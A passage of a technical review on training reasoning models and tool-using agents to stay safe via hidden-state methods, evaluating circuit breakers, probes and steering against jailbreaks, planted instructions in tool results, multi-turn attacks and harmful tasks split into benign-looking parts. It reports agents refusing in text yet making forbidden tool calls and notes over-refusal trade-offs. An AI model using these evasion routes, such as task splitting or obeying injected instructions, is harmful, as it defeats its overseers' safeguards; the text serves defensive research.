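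The pruning experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike random deletion, it spares the weights that matter for refusal, so some shift towards refusal was likely even if reasoning had masked nothing. Li and colleagues also chose the two percentages based on how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench. And a model that has lost the weights it reasons with may write lower-quality harmful answers, which a classifier could label safe. The hypothesis that safety survives in some form seems well supported, but it is less certain that reasoning actively suppresses it.

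### How SafeReAct uses the pruned model

The pruned model is no use as a product, but its hidden states can serve as a target. SafeReAct trains adapters on the full model to minimise

alignment loss = sum over chosen layers of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x + reminder)‖

Here x is a harmful request from HarmBench, h is the trained model's hidden state, and h_safe is the pruned copy's hidden state when the same request is followed by an instruction not to produce harmful content. The retain loss is the distance between the trained and original models' hidden states on about a thousand long mathematical traces from LIMO. The weights on the two losses follow the same schedule as in rerouting.

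Unlike rerouting, SafeReAct gives each request a specific target, a state from which the pruned model tends to refuse. It also needs no harmful answers, so no answer text can clash with the model's own style. This may be why it worked on the Qwen-based models. But SafeReAct changes both the data and the target, so its success doesn't show which one limited circuit breakers.

The method reduced harmful replies to at most 1% on JailbreakBench and AdvBench for all four models and lowered scores on either mathematics test by no more than two points. On two other models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen, harmful replies on JailbreakBench fell from 23% to 2% and from 27% to 3%, respectively. On a medical model, the rate of harmful replies fell from 66% to 6%, and accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose by no more than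 two points, to 4% at most, though Li and colleagues counted only replies that contained stock refusal phrases.

The near-zero rates deserve some caution because neither benchmark is fully independent of the method. JailbreakBench helped to choose the pruned model, and the safety examples that protected some weights from pruning came from AdvBench. The main experiments also use lists of harmful requests, without the range of attacks in the 2024 circuit-breaker tests. Those attacks matter because SafeReAct works by restoring refusal, and nothing in its loss covers the harmful reply that would follow if refusal failed. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to act in that case.

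### Deciding before the trace begins

Chen and colleagues' PreSafe goes further in the same direction by training a reasoning model to decide, before it writes any of its trace, whether to refuse.

The trainer first collects decisions from a safe model, such as the same reasoning model with its trace switched off, and trains a small text classifier to imitate them. The classifier then gives each of about 8,000 training prompts a probability of refusal, q. A temporary linear layer, similar to a probe, reads the reasoning model's average hidden state over the prompt and produces its own probability, p. Training minimises

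decision loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

If q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Raising p to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.33, the minimum for that q. Training on this loss also changes the reasoning model's own weights, so that its hidden states carry a clearer signal about whether to refuse. The trainer also uses ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse harmful prompts immediately and reason about harmless ones, then discards the linear layer.

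An ablation on R1-7B shows how much the hidden-state term contributes:

| Training of R1-7B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on text only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the decision loss | 5.4% | 18.8% |

StrongREJECT consists of direct requests that violate policy, and imitating refusals was enough to handle most of them. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the hidden-state term accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. Although it covers only one model, this is some of the best evidence that training on hidden states adds something to refusal training in a reasoning model.

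With PreSafe, attack success on WildJailbreak was between 14.0% and 24.8% across six reasoning models. The models also refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of 500 ordinary requests. R1-7B's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4%, a large increase for a test of everyday instructions, but the two Qwen3 models refused less than before.

A model that makes its safety decision before reasoning can avoid generating a long and possibly dangerous trace, but it can base that decision only on the prompt. If its reasoning about a harmless-looking question becomes dangerous after 3,000 tokens, the model has already made its decision, and neither of PreSafe's losses trains it on what to do next.

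### Rewarding a safe trace

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on the reasoning trace in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*. Their method, CRAFT, is aimed at models that write something harmful in their reasoning and then refuse in the answer.

CRAFT takes the hidden state at the last token of the trace and maps it to a shorter vector, z. In its first stage, contrastive learning pulls the vectors for similar traces together and pushes different kinds apart, so that safe, unsafe and "rethink" traces form three groups. Rethink traces are those that aren't clearly harmful but need reconsidering. In the second stage, the model writes traces and answers and earns three rewards:

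- latent reward = α cos(z, safe centre) − β cos(z, unsafe centre) + γ cos(z, rethink centre)
- text reward = 2P − 1
- consistency reward = 1 − |p − P|

P is an outside evaluator's estimate that the answer is safe, p is an estimate computed from z, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. If the hidden state suggests an unsafe trace (p = 0.2) but the answer looks safe (P = 0.9), the consistency reward is only 0.3. It would be 1 if both estimates were 0.9, but also if both were 0.1, so the other two rewards have to steer the model towards safety.

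On JailbreakBench, the share of harmful content in R1-8B's traces fell from 0.690 to 0.051, and the harmfulness score of its answers fell from 0.450 to 0.001. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share in traces fell from 0.687 to 0.165 and the score for answers from 0.370 to 0.056, so a loss or reward based on a trace's hidden state can work on a Qwen model. Without the contrastive stage, and therefore without either reward that uses z, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 0.423 across traces and answers, compared with 0.099 for the full method. IPO, which trains on preferences between written traces, reached 0.130, so it is possible to get most of this benefit without using hidden states.

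The ability scores are harder to interpret. R1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 91.8% to 98.9%, a surprising gain for safety training. Luo and colleagues included harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal, but their main results don't measure it.

They also offer a proof that the consistency reward rules out unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer. The proof assumes that a model can shift the hidden state at the end of its trace without changing anything it writes. But such a model could earn the reward while leaving its trace unchanged, so the proof guarantees only that the two scores agree, not that the reasoning is safe. Reinforcement learning mainly changes which texts a model is likely to write, so it may not easily lead to this outcome, and the measured traces did improve.

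### Where in a trace an intervention works

None of these training methods shows which part of the trace matters most, but *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer by editing hidden states while the model runs. It used 170 pairs of safe and unsafe traces, each pair written for the same prompt, to find a direction that favours safe reasoning. It then added this direction once, at layer 20, to the hidden state of the third token in R1-8B's trace. The weights stayed frozen, and the model wrote everything afterwards without further edits.

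On StrongREJECT, that single edit raised the share of outputs with both a safe trace and a safe answer from 29.1% to 82.1%. A linear gate, which selects the requests that get the edit, kept refusals of harmless requests at 5.4%, almost the same as before. Without the gate, the rate was 10.7%.

The gain depended heavily on the edit's timing. With the same direction and size, the edit produced a gain of 27 to 55 points at the second to sixth tokens, and 8 to 12 points at the seventh to ninth. When the researchers made the trace begin with a neutral phrase such as "First," the best place for the edit moved to the fourth token after the phrase. The edit seems to work where the model is choosing how to approach the request, rather than at a fixed position.

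R1-8B usually opens its trace with "Okay, so I'm", and the edit at "so" nearly always changed the next word from "I" to "the". Changing that word while leaving the hidden states alone produced 49.6 of the 50.7 points gained in this test. Editing the hidden state while forcing the model to write "I" produced no gain, so editing one state had no lasting benefit unless it changed the text.

This bears on whether a reasoning model could recover from a circuit breaker. If one hidden state changes but the next token doesn't, the model continues much as before. A circuit breaker can disturb every harmful token, so it should be harder to recover from than a single edit. But developers would need to check that it changes what the model writes, because a large shift in hidden states may not. The result also casts doubt on treating each token as an equal and independent chance to stop a harmful answer,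 since intervening near the start seems to be much more effective.

Over the first few tokens of the trace, probes became better at distinguishing unsafe outputs from safe ones, while fixed edits became less effective. The probability that a probe ranked a randomly chosen unsafe output above a randomly chosen safe one rose from 0.65 with the prompt alone to 0.75 at the fifth token, where guessing would give 0.5. The gain from a fixed edit fell from 55 points at the second token to 27 at the fifth. These results favour using both, with the edit applied early and the probe used later.

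The main results come from distilled models. On Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, already safe in roughly 80% of cases, Zhang and colleagues found in a single run that an edit at the first token raised safety by 5.9 points and one at the fifth lowered it by 4.8. The tests also stop at the ninth token, so they don't show what an edit would do at the five-thousandth, where the reasoning might again turn either safe or harmful.

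### Which tokens the loss should cover

The rerouting loss covers every token of a harmful example, so a long trace dilutes its focus on the harmful content. Suppose 400 of a trace's 8,000 tokens contain dangerous detail. If the loss averages over all tokens, 95% of its weight falls on ordinary planning and checking. Harmless traces in the retain set contain the same kinds of sentences, so the rerouting and retain losses would conflict.

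SafeReAct and PreSafe avoid the conflict by applying their safety losses to the prompt. CRAFT uses only the last token of the trace. By then a reader may already have the dangerous detail, although the reward can still train the model to write a different trace next time. REACT's results support concentrating on the opening of the trace, at least for harm that is foreseeable from the prompt. For harm that emerges later, applying the loss would require locating the point where the reasoning becomes harmful.

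Self-ReSET's guard model already marks the first unsafe token in a trace. A rerouting loss could start at that token, and the retain loss could cover the harmless tokens before it. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the guard's mistakes would carry over into training. It would also be less simple than the original method, since the developer would need a second model to label every trace.

Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think late intervention is possible. They made models continue from unsafe fragments of different lengths, and the models trained with Self-ReSET kept recovering as the fragments grew longer. On a set where the unsafe turn was harder to recognise, Self-ReSET gave safe replies in only 23.5% of cases on R1-7B and 37% on R1-8B, though the untrained models gave none. Self-ReSET teaches recovery through rewards on text, so these results don't show that a hidden-state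 loss would work as well.

There is little evidence on how these methods perform on traces of many thousands of tokens. CRAFT's evaluation allowed up to 31,000 tokens, but Luo and colleagues report average scores and don't separate long traces from short ones. REACT learned its direction from sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. SafeReAct's retain set contains long traces, but its harmful set contains only prompts. None of the papers on these hidden-state methods reports how safety changes as the trace grows.

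### Considering harm and planning it

A model that reasons about safety has to think about harm. In one trace, it may name a poison, work out why someone might want it and conclude that it should refuse. In another, it may name the same poison and choose a dose. A loss that treats both traces as harmful would penalize the reasoning that leads to refusal.

CRAFT's rethink group gives some idea of whether hidden states can be used to distinguish such traces. Luo and colleagues drew a line from the average safe trace to the average unsafe one and measured where the average rethink trace fell along it, with 0 at the safe end and 1 at the unsafe end. It fell at 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, but at 0.79 for R1-8B and 0.83 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, both reasoning models. So in the reasoning models, traces in which the model reconsiders are, on average, closer to unsafe traces than to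 safe ones on this scale. A loss that acted along this one direction would probably disrupt much useful deliberation.

Their distances also show that rethink traces differ in other ways. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average rethink trace lies about 54 units off the line, while the safe and unsafe averages are only 42 units apart. The model therefore seems to represent reconsidering separately, so a loss that gives it a separate target, as CRAFT's does, could in principle leave it alone. But rethink traces are ambiguous cases, not quite the same as traces that examine a clearly harmful request and refuse it, and the measurement uses only the final token.

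Evaluation can also blur the distinction. In the example that opens the CRAFT paper, a user asks for an anonymous letter calling a colleague's interracial marriage disgusting. Before CRAFT training, the model repeats the insult in its trace, explains that it is harmful and refuses. Luo and colleagues count this as a failure because the offensive wording appears in the reasoning. After CRAFT training, the model condemns such language without repeating it. This is arguably an improvement if users can read the trace, but someone reading traces to find out what users had asked for would learn less.

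### Whether the trace remains useful for monitoring

Developers read reasoning traces partly to catch plans that don't show in the final answer. Training that makes traces look safe could undermine this if the model learned to leave such plans out of the trace. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which trace monitors became fragile under optimisation pressure, and note that a written trace may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

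None of the experiments on SafeReAct, PreSafe, CRAFT or REACT directly tests for this, which would require comparing how often a monitor caught the same kind of misbehaviour before and after training. Luo and colleagues come closest because they score traces and answers separately. Both become safer, and the results on JailbreakBench are similar when Llama Guard replaces GPT-4o as the judge. But harmful text would decrease whether the model had stopped planning harm or had only stopped writing it down. REACT's probes read an unedited model, so they don't show whether a probe would work as well after training had changed the states it reads.

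## Whether harmful tool calls resemble harmful text inside the model

An agent can do harm with a tool call that contains no harmful words. For example, paying a supplier $400 is routine if the user asked for it, but fraud if the instruction came from a stranger's email. Representation-level training would carry over from text to tools more easily if harmful tool calls produced the same pattern of activations in the model as harmful text.

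### The function-calling experiment

Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on function calls with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wrote 100 requests intended to produce harmful actions, in categories such as cybercrime, fraud and harassment. They gave the model functions like those of a working agent, such as sending messages or opening web addresses. In the direct setting, the model could reply with or without a function call. In the forced setting, it had to begin its reply with a function's name, which major providers allow developers to require.

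Rerouting made the model much less compliant in both settings. In the forced setting, it cut compliance by 84% and 83% compared with the paper's baselines. These are relative reductions, so a model that had complied with 80 of the 100 requests would still comply with about 13. The rerouted model performed as well as before on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of ordinary function calling.

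Circuit breakers are meant for cases where the model can't open with a refusal, so the forced setting is the more informative of the two.

But each test consisted of one explicit request and one call. The request described the harm, and every later hidden state depends on the request, so the circuit breaker may have responded to the request's harmful text. The experiment shows that rerouting can stop openly harmful calls when the training data includes similar ones. It doesn't show that protection carries over from text to calls, because the training data included function calls and the researchers didn't compare the result with a model trained on harmful text alone.

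### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) looked directly for the internal signatures. They distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, in which an action doesn't fit the interaction that led to it. The agent may use the wrong tool, lack the user's authorisation or follow an instruction from an untrusted source. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays it. The vendor and amount are correct, but the user had authorised only a review.

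The researchers built matched pairs of trajectories to isolate each kind of harm. For harmful content, they used 258 pairs of simulated conversations, with the same scenario and tools within each pair. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use. The agent declines in one version and explains how in the other.

The data for unsafe tool use consists of 180 pairs in which every message and the final call are identical. The two versions differ only in the schema of the called tool, which describes to the model what the tool does and what each parameter is for. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The safe schema names the parameters "username" and "password" and describes each. The unsafe schema names them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so nothing in it indicates which one should receive the password.

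At each layer, Jiao and Anderson computed a direction from the hidden states at the last token:

v = average of (h_unsafe − h_safe), scaled to length 1

A trajectory's score is v · h. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unsafe trajectory scores higher, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. The researchers always tested a direction on pairs they hadn't used to compute it.

The internal signal for unsafe tool use reached a rank accuracy of 0.98 in general-purpose models and 0.94 in guard models such as Llama Guard. The guards' own verdicts on the same tool-use pairs were no better than chance, although their verdicts on harmful content had a rank accuracy above 0.7. The signal was strongest in the intermediate layers and declined towards the last layer, which produces the verdict.

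A control experiment made it less likely that the direction merely detected a badly written schema. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, rank accuracy in Qwen3-4B fell from 0.98 to 0.54.

In both general-purpose models, the directions for harmful tool calls and harmful text were nearly unrelated, with a cosine close to zero through most layers. Unreliable estimates could also produce a cosine near zero, so the researchers split each set of pairs in half and computed a direction from each half. The two directions for the same kind of harm had a cosine of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so unreliable estimates are unlikely to explain the result.

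Suppose the content direction is (1, 0) and the tool-use direction is (0, 1). If a safe call has the hidden state (3, 4) and an unsafe one has (3, 6), the content direction gives both a score of 3, but the tool-use direction separates them, with scores of 4 and 6. In the three guards, each direction did rank pairs of its own kind better than pairs of the other kind.

A further control is less convincing than it looks. On a single benchmark, Jiao and Anderson removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from safe ones, then trained a classifier for each of the two kinds of harm. The classifiers scored 0.75–0.78 on their own kind and only 0.30–0.37 on the other, where guessing gives 0.5. But if the removed direction was the difference between the safe and unsafe averages, what remains of the two harm directions must point opposite ways, and scores below 0.5 would follow largely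 from the arithmetic.

The main comparison also covers only a narrow part of unsafe tool use. An unclear parameter name is a mild hazard, and the researchers didn't rerun the agent to see whether the name caused a mistake. The pairs don't vary the user's authorisation or the source of an instruction.

Six broader benchmarks do include those cases. A linear probe trained on all six averaged 80.7 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the safe and unsafe classes equally, compared with 62.3 for the best guard. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6. Much of what it learned was evidently specific to the benchmarks, so unsafe actions seem unlikely to share a single general signature.

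Rerouting trains a circuit breaker to respond to whatever distinguishes its harmful set from its retain set. If both sets contain only text, that difference will probably lie mostly along the content direction, and an unsafe tool call in ordinary language may hardly trigger it. Jiao and Anderson didn't train any circuit breakers, so this is an inference from the geometry.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

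Models' behavior also suggests that a model can be safe in its text but not in its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated domains. Models that refused a harmful request in their written reply sometimes attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened in 219 cases even with system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) that stressed safety.

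The wording of the system prompt changed the models' tool-call safety by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Enforcing rules on the calls while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. Such enforcement can catch a bad call, but representation-level training would have to make the model less inclined to attempt one.

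Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, examined the same gap inside seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. On average, the models gave a harmful answer after 74.5% of the calls they made for these requests. Across all the models, 33.6% of those calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

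The researchers then tested whether the internal direction for written refusal also controls the tool call. They identified this direction with the tool removed, then pushed hidden states along it at the point where the model either calls the tool or doesn't. They compared the effect with that of pushing along a random direction.

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call | Calls with a written refusal | Change in call rate from refusal direction |
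|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 23.7% | Not measurable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 11.5% | −5.8 points |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 27.5% | Not measurable |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | Not measurable |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 44.0% | −33.3 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 46.6% | −71.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 43.2% | +11.9 points |

Pushing Mistral-Nemo towards refusal stopped most of its tool calls, but the same push made Qwen2.5-7B produce more. In three models, the call rate in the comparison condition left no room to measure an effect. A loss that pushes harmful states towards refusal, as HARC does, therefore needs separate testing on each model before anyone relies on it to stop tool calls.

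Safety training on text sometimes reduced harmful tool calls too. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which contained a tool call. The rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 on Hermes-3 and 61.5 on Mistral-Nemo. These models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

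The other four runs were less useful. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of calls, and Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%. The researchers trained each model only once. They also used an ordinary loss on output text, so a representation loss might transfer better or worse.

The operation a request asks for affected the call rate more than its topic did, which also bears on what a harmful set should contain. Replacing the harmful operation with a neutral one changed the call rate by an average of 19 points, compared with 8 for replacing the harmful topic. When the request kept the harmful topic but asked for something like fact-checking or education, six of the seven models almost always fetched the page. Training that disrupted calls based on topic alone would therefore block a lot of legitimate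 work.

Withholding a tool call doesn't always prevent harm. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool, but it gave harmful written answers to 59.5% of the requests without calling it, so a developer's safeguards have to cover written answers as well as tool calls.

The tool in this study could only fetch pages, so a model that refused after using it had usually done little damage. If a model refuses only after sending a payment, the harm has already happened.

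### Instructions planted in tool results

An agent may also encounter harmful instructions through indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads through a tool. The agent may obey the instruction as if it came from the user. The resulting action can look ordinary, which makes it hard to catch with a method based on detecting harmful content.

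Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, trained linear probes to distinguish hijacked from normal runs of nine open models on simulated banking tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal runs, the probes caught 85.7% to 100% of hijacked ones. They worked better on the hidden state where the tool's result came in than on the one where the model made its next call. On Qwen3-14B, for example, detection was 97% at the earlier position and 53% at the later one. The paper calls its detector a circuit breaker, but the detector only reads hidden states and doesn't retrain the model.

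These probes may not detect whether a model is about to obey a planted instruction. Planted instructions hijacked Llama-3-8B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma-3-12B in every test, so the normal runs for those models presumably came from tasks without an attack. A probe could then separate hijacked runs from normal ones just by detecting that the tool result contained an instruction.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this confusion by studying exposure explicitly in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They labelled a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whatever the agent did next. They tested eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.

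The probes read the hidden state just before the model began its reply. The hardest test used task environments, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. On this test, a probe ranked a random exposed turn above a random clean one with a probability between 0.934 and 0.979, depending on the model (0.977 for Kimi-K3). The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test, so these figures are probably slightly too high. Still, a signal like this is evidently present in models far larger than any with published rerouting results.

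The best layer varied widely between models. It was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and the 38th of 78 in the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The signal also weakened once the model had written its tool call. A loss applied only to the call's tokens, at layers chosen for another model, might therefore miss where this information is clearest.

The probes remained accurate against attacks adapted to the agent, including some that hijacked it. Dong and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and action. They found two main patterns of failure in 634 exposed turns that the probes had detected. Either the model's written reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it identified the risk and the agent acted unsafely anyway. The signal that the probes detect was already present in base versions of two of the models, so it seems to come from pre-training, and later training doesn't reliably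 connect it to safe behavior.

When the probe detected exposure, the researchers inserted a short passage of cautious reasoning at the start of the model's reply. On a set of difficult tasks, this lowered the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 65.6% to 69.1% on Qwen3-8B and fell from 92.4% to 89.7% on Qwen3.5-27B. A separate system could therefore use the signal to reduce successful attacks, but these results don't show whether training could make the model act on it unaided.

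### Why a detectable signal may not be enough

A probe shows that a hidden state contains certain information, but not that the model uses it to choose its next action or that changing that part of the state would change the action.

Nawal and colleagues found that in all seven of their models, the direction associated with a harmful operation pointed away from the direction associated with making a call, with cosines between −0.44 and −0.95. If the first direction suppressed calls, removing it should have produced more of them. On new requests, removing it increased calls in only four models, by 2.0 to 9.5 points. On the requests the researchers had used to find the direction, the increase was 12.8 to 50.7 points in five models, so testing only on those requests would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

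Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found two directions that separated attacks cleanly but didn't affect whether the model obeyed them. His method therefore requires a causal test. He computes a direction from the difference between runs in which the model follows a planted instruction and runs in which it resists. To pass the test, subtracting the direction must make the model obey less often, and adding it must make the model obey more often. Four of his five models passed both parts. The fifth already obeyed every planted instruction, so adding the direction couldn't make it obey more often.

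CounterSteer then applies the direction to every token of a tool result while the model reads it:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − s·d) / ‖h − s·d‖

Here h is the hidden state, d is the direction, s is the strength of the edit, and the scaling restores the state's original length. If h is (3, 4), d is (0, 1) and s is 4, the subtraction gives (3, 0), which is then scaled to (5, 0). Rerouting also rotates the hidden state, but this edit applies to all tool results, so the model doesn't have to detect the harmful ones.

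Across the five models, the edit lowered attack success on a standard agent benchmark from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models still completed at least 92.9% as many harmless tasks as before, though GLM-4.5-Air completed only 78.8% as many on a harder benchmark. The five included gpt-oss-20b and a thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so changing hidden states can alter how a mixture-of-experts reasoning model uses tools. This is encouraging for representation-level training, but CounterSteer leaves the weights unchanged, and training would still have to produce a similar effect without the shortcuts described earlier.

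The edit worked less well when the call itself was legitimate and the attacker controlled only a value in it. In an adaptive test on gpt-oss-20b, attackers succeeded on 13 of 18 such tasks against the edit, but on only one of 18 against SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model on preferences between outputs. Russinovich found that a probe could detect the model's decision when it wrote the value, but not at the earlier points he examined. Steering at either stage didn't remove the decision. Since SecAlign did much better, the failure of a single-direction edit doesn't show that training will fail too.

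The difference between exposure and obedience is a more serious obstacle for a training loss. An agent that reads a poisoned email and ignores it is just as exposed as one that obeys it. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could detect exposure in other models' transcripts about as well as those models' own probes could. The signal must therefore come largely from the text, since Qwen3-8B's activations couldn't show what another agent was about to do.

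If a developer put every state in which the agent has read a planted instruction into the harmful set, the model might learn to break down whenever it read one. Anyone could then disable the agent by hiding such an instruction in a web page. The harmful set should instead contain runs in which the agent obeys the instruction, and the retain set should contain runs in which it reads the same text and continues the user's task.

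It seems harder to tell from hidden states whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction than whether it was exposed to one. In one of Jiao and Anderson's six benchmarks, a trajectory counts as unsafe only if the agent carries out the planted task. Their linear probe on Qwen3-4B had its lowest macro-F1 on that benchmark, 65.1, even though it used the whole trajectory, including the agent's actions. Dong and colleagues used different measures and models, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a loss that has to separate obedience from exposure probably has a weaker signal.

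Some instructions in tool results are also legitimate. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a bill according to the details in an attached document. On gpt-oss-20b, all the attacks that succeeded despite CounterSteer in the main benchmark run involved tasks like this, in which the user had told the agent to follow retrieved material.

These 2026 studies trained probes, fine-tuned models on written refusals or edited hidden states while the model ran. None trained an agent with a representation-level loss, so only the 2024 experiment measured how such a loss affects tool calls. Extending the loss to unsafe tool use would probably require pairs of examples that differ in little except what makes the call unsafe. For payments, the harmful set would include a payment the user hadn't authorised, and the retain set would include the same payment with authorisation. If trained only on unauthorised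 payments, the model might learn to fail at every payment.

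## Harm spread over many steps that each look benign

An unauthorised payment is a single bad tool call, so matched examples of good and bad payments could teach a model to avoid it. But an agent can also do damage through a series of calls, each of which would be acceptable on its own.

Suppose a kitchen agent controls a salt dispenser, and a soup recipe needs one spoonful. The developer puts requests for ten spoonfuls in the harmful set and requests for one spoonful in the retain set. If the agent then gets ten separate requests for one spoonful, each step resembles the retain set, so the soup is ruined without any single step triggering the safeguard. A loss of max(0, spoonfuls − 2) would be 0 at each step but 8 if applied to the total.

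### One conversation, one planner or separate sessions

Whether a better loss could help depends on what the agent has in its context when it acts.

If all ten requests arrive in one conversation, the agent can read the earlier ones, so the tenth request can produce a different hidden state from the first even if the wording is identical. A training loss could act on that difference if the model represents it.

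Alternatively, one agent may hold the whole plan. Someone asks it to do something harmful, or it arrives at that goal in its own reasoning, and it then divides the work into steps that each look benign. The plan appears as text in its context, so a representation-level loss could act while the agent is still planning. That would help less if the agent's software later removed the plan to save space, or handed each step to another agent that had never seen the plan.

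An attacker may also split a harmful task across separate sessions, none of which includes the other requests. Each session would then have the same text, and so the same hidden states, as a harmless user's session. A representation loss could in principle target harm that builds up in one conversation or follows from one agent's plan, but it has no harmful representation to act on when no session contains the plan.

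### Circuit breakers in longer conversations

The best direct evidence on a single conversation comes from Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), they tested the rerouted Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues released, running 20 automated multi-turn attempts for each of ten harmful objectives. The attempts succeeded 54.2% of the time against the rerouted model and 64.2% against the original, so circuit breakers lowered the success rate by only about a sixth.

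Zou and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 3.8% against the rerouted model, but in single-turn tests with different requests, attacks and judges. The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Success against the rerouted model also varied widely by objective, from 7.1% to 94.4% across the ten. The researchers found that their automated judge didn't always agree with their own definition of success, which makes both overall rates somewhat uncertain. Still, the model didn't comply when they asked for the same things directly, so the conversation seems to have made a difference.

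To see why, they examined five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. They trained a probe to distinguish Zou and colleagues' harmful set from their retain set, using the model's hidden states at layer 20, one of the two layers where rerouting had applied its loss. The probe correctly classified 99.9% of unseen single-turn tokens. They then ran the final harmful reply from each conversation through the model repeatedly, including more of the earlier turns before it each time.

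The probe usually labelled fewer of those tokens harmful as the history grew, and the sharpest drop generally came with the first earlier turn added. With the full history, the states were closer to the retain set than to the harmful set. The original Llama-3-8B showed the same trend at its last layer, so rerouting didn't create the problem. Presenting the whole history as a single message made almost no difference, which suggests that the history's content matters more than its division into turns.

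The circuit breaker failed to stop the final replies here, even though their text was harmful. This is a serious exception to the idea that a harmful answer produces much the same internal state however someone obtains it.

The result may mean that the model represents the reply as less harmful in that context, or that the probe and the circuit breaker, both trained on single exchanges, fail to detect how the model represents harm in a long conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could be detecting some other difference between the two kinds of text. If the training data is the problem, adding long conversations to the harmful set might fix it, but the study did not test this, and five conversations are too few to establish which explanation is right.

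### When no session contains the plan

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DeCompBench, a benchmark that tests agents on harmful tasks split into parts that are each meant to look benign in isolation. It has 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a simulated company with real software for databases, messages and shared files. Three guard models that saw each part by itself labelled about 97% of the parts benign.

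The researchers gave each agent the task either whole or split into a sequence of parts, six on average. They cleared the conversation after each part, to imitate someone who uses a different account each time, so only the agent's earlier changes to files and databases carried over.

| Agents | Refused whole task | Refused any part of split task | Completed whole task | Completed split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
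| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Depending on the agent, 67.9% to 97.2% of the remaining failures on split tasks came from mistakes in using the software rather than refusals. More capable agents could therefore complete more of these tasks even if they refused just as often. A small Llama model with its refusals removed never refused a whole task, but it never completed one either, so an attacker has a reason to split the task and give the parts to a more capable model that still has its safeguards.

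The high refusal rates on whole tasks are mildly encouraging for cases where one agent holds the plan. These models detect most of the goals when shown them, so a loss on hidden states would probably have a signal to train on. It's less clear that the signal would be as strong for a goal the agent formed itself.

Kothamasu and colleagues compare whole tasks only with split tasks whose history they cleared, so their main results don't separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of forgetting the earlier parts. They also ran some of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that spreads a harmful task over the turns of a conversation. Refusal rates fell from 20.3–54.5% on whole tasks to 7.4–24.4% on split ones. The agents refused more of the split tasks here than on DeCompBench, but the drop suggests that a model can fail to connect the parts even when the history is available.

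*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a real case of divided work. The attackers reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, broke a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks, and coordinated the work across multiple interactions.

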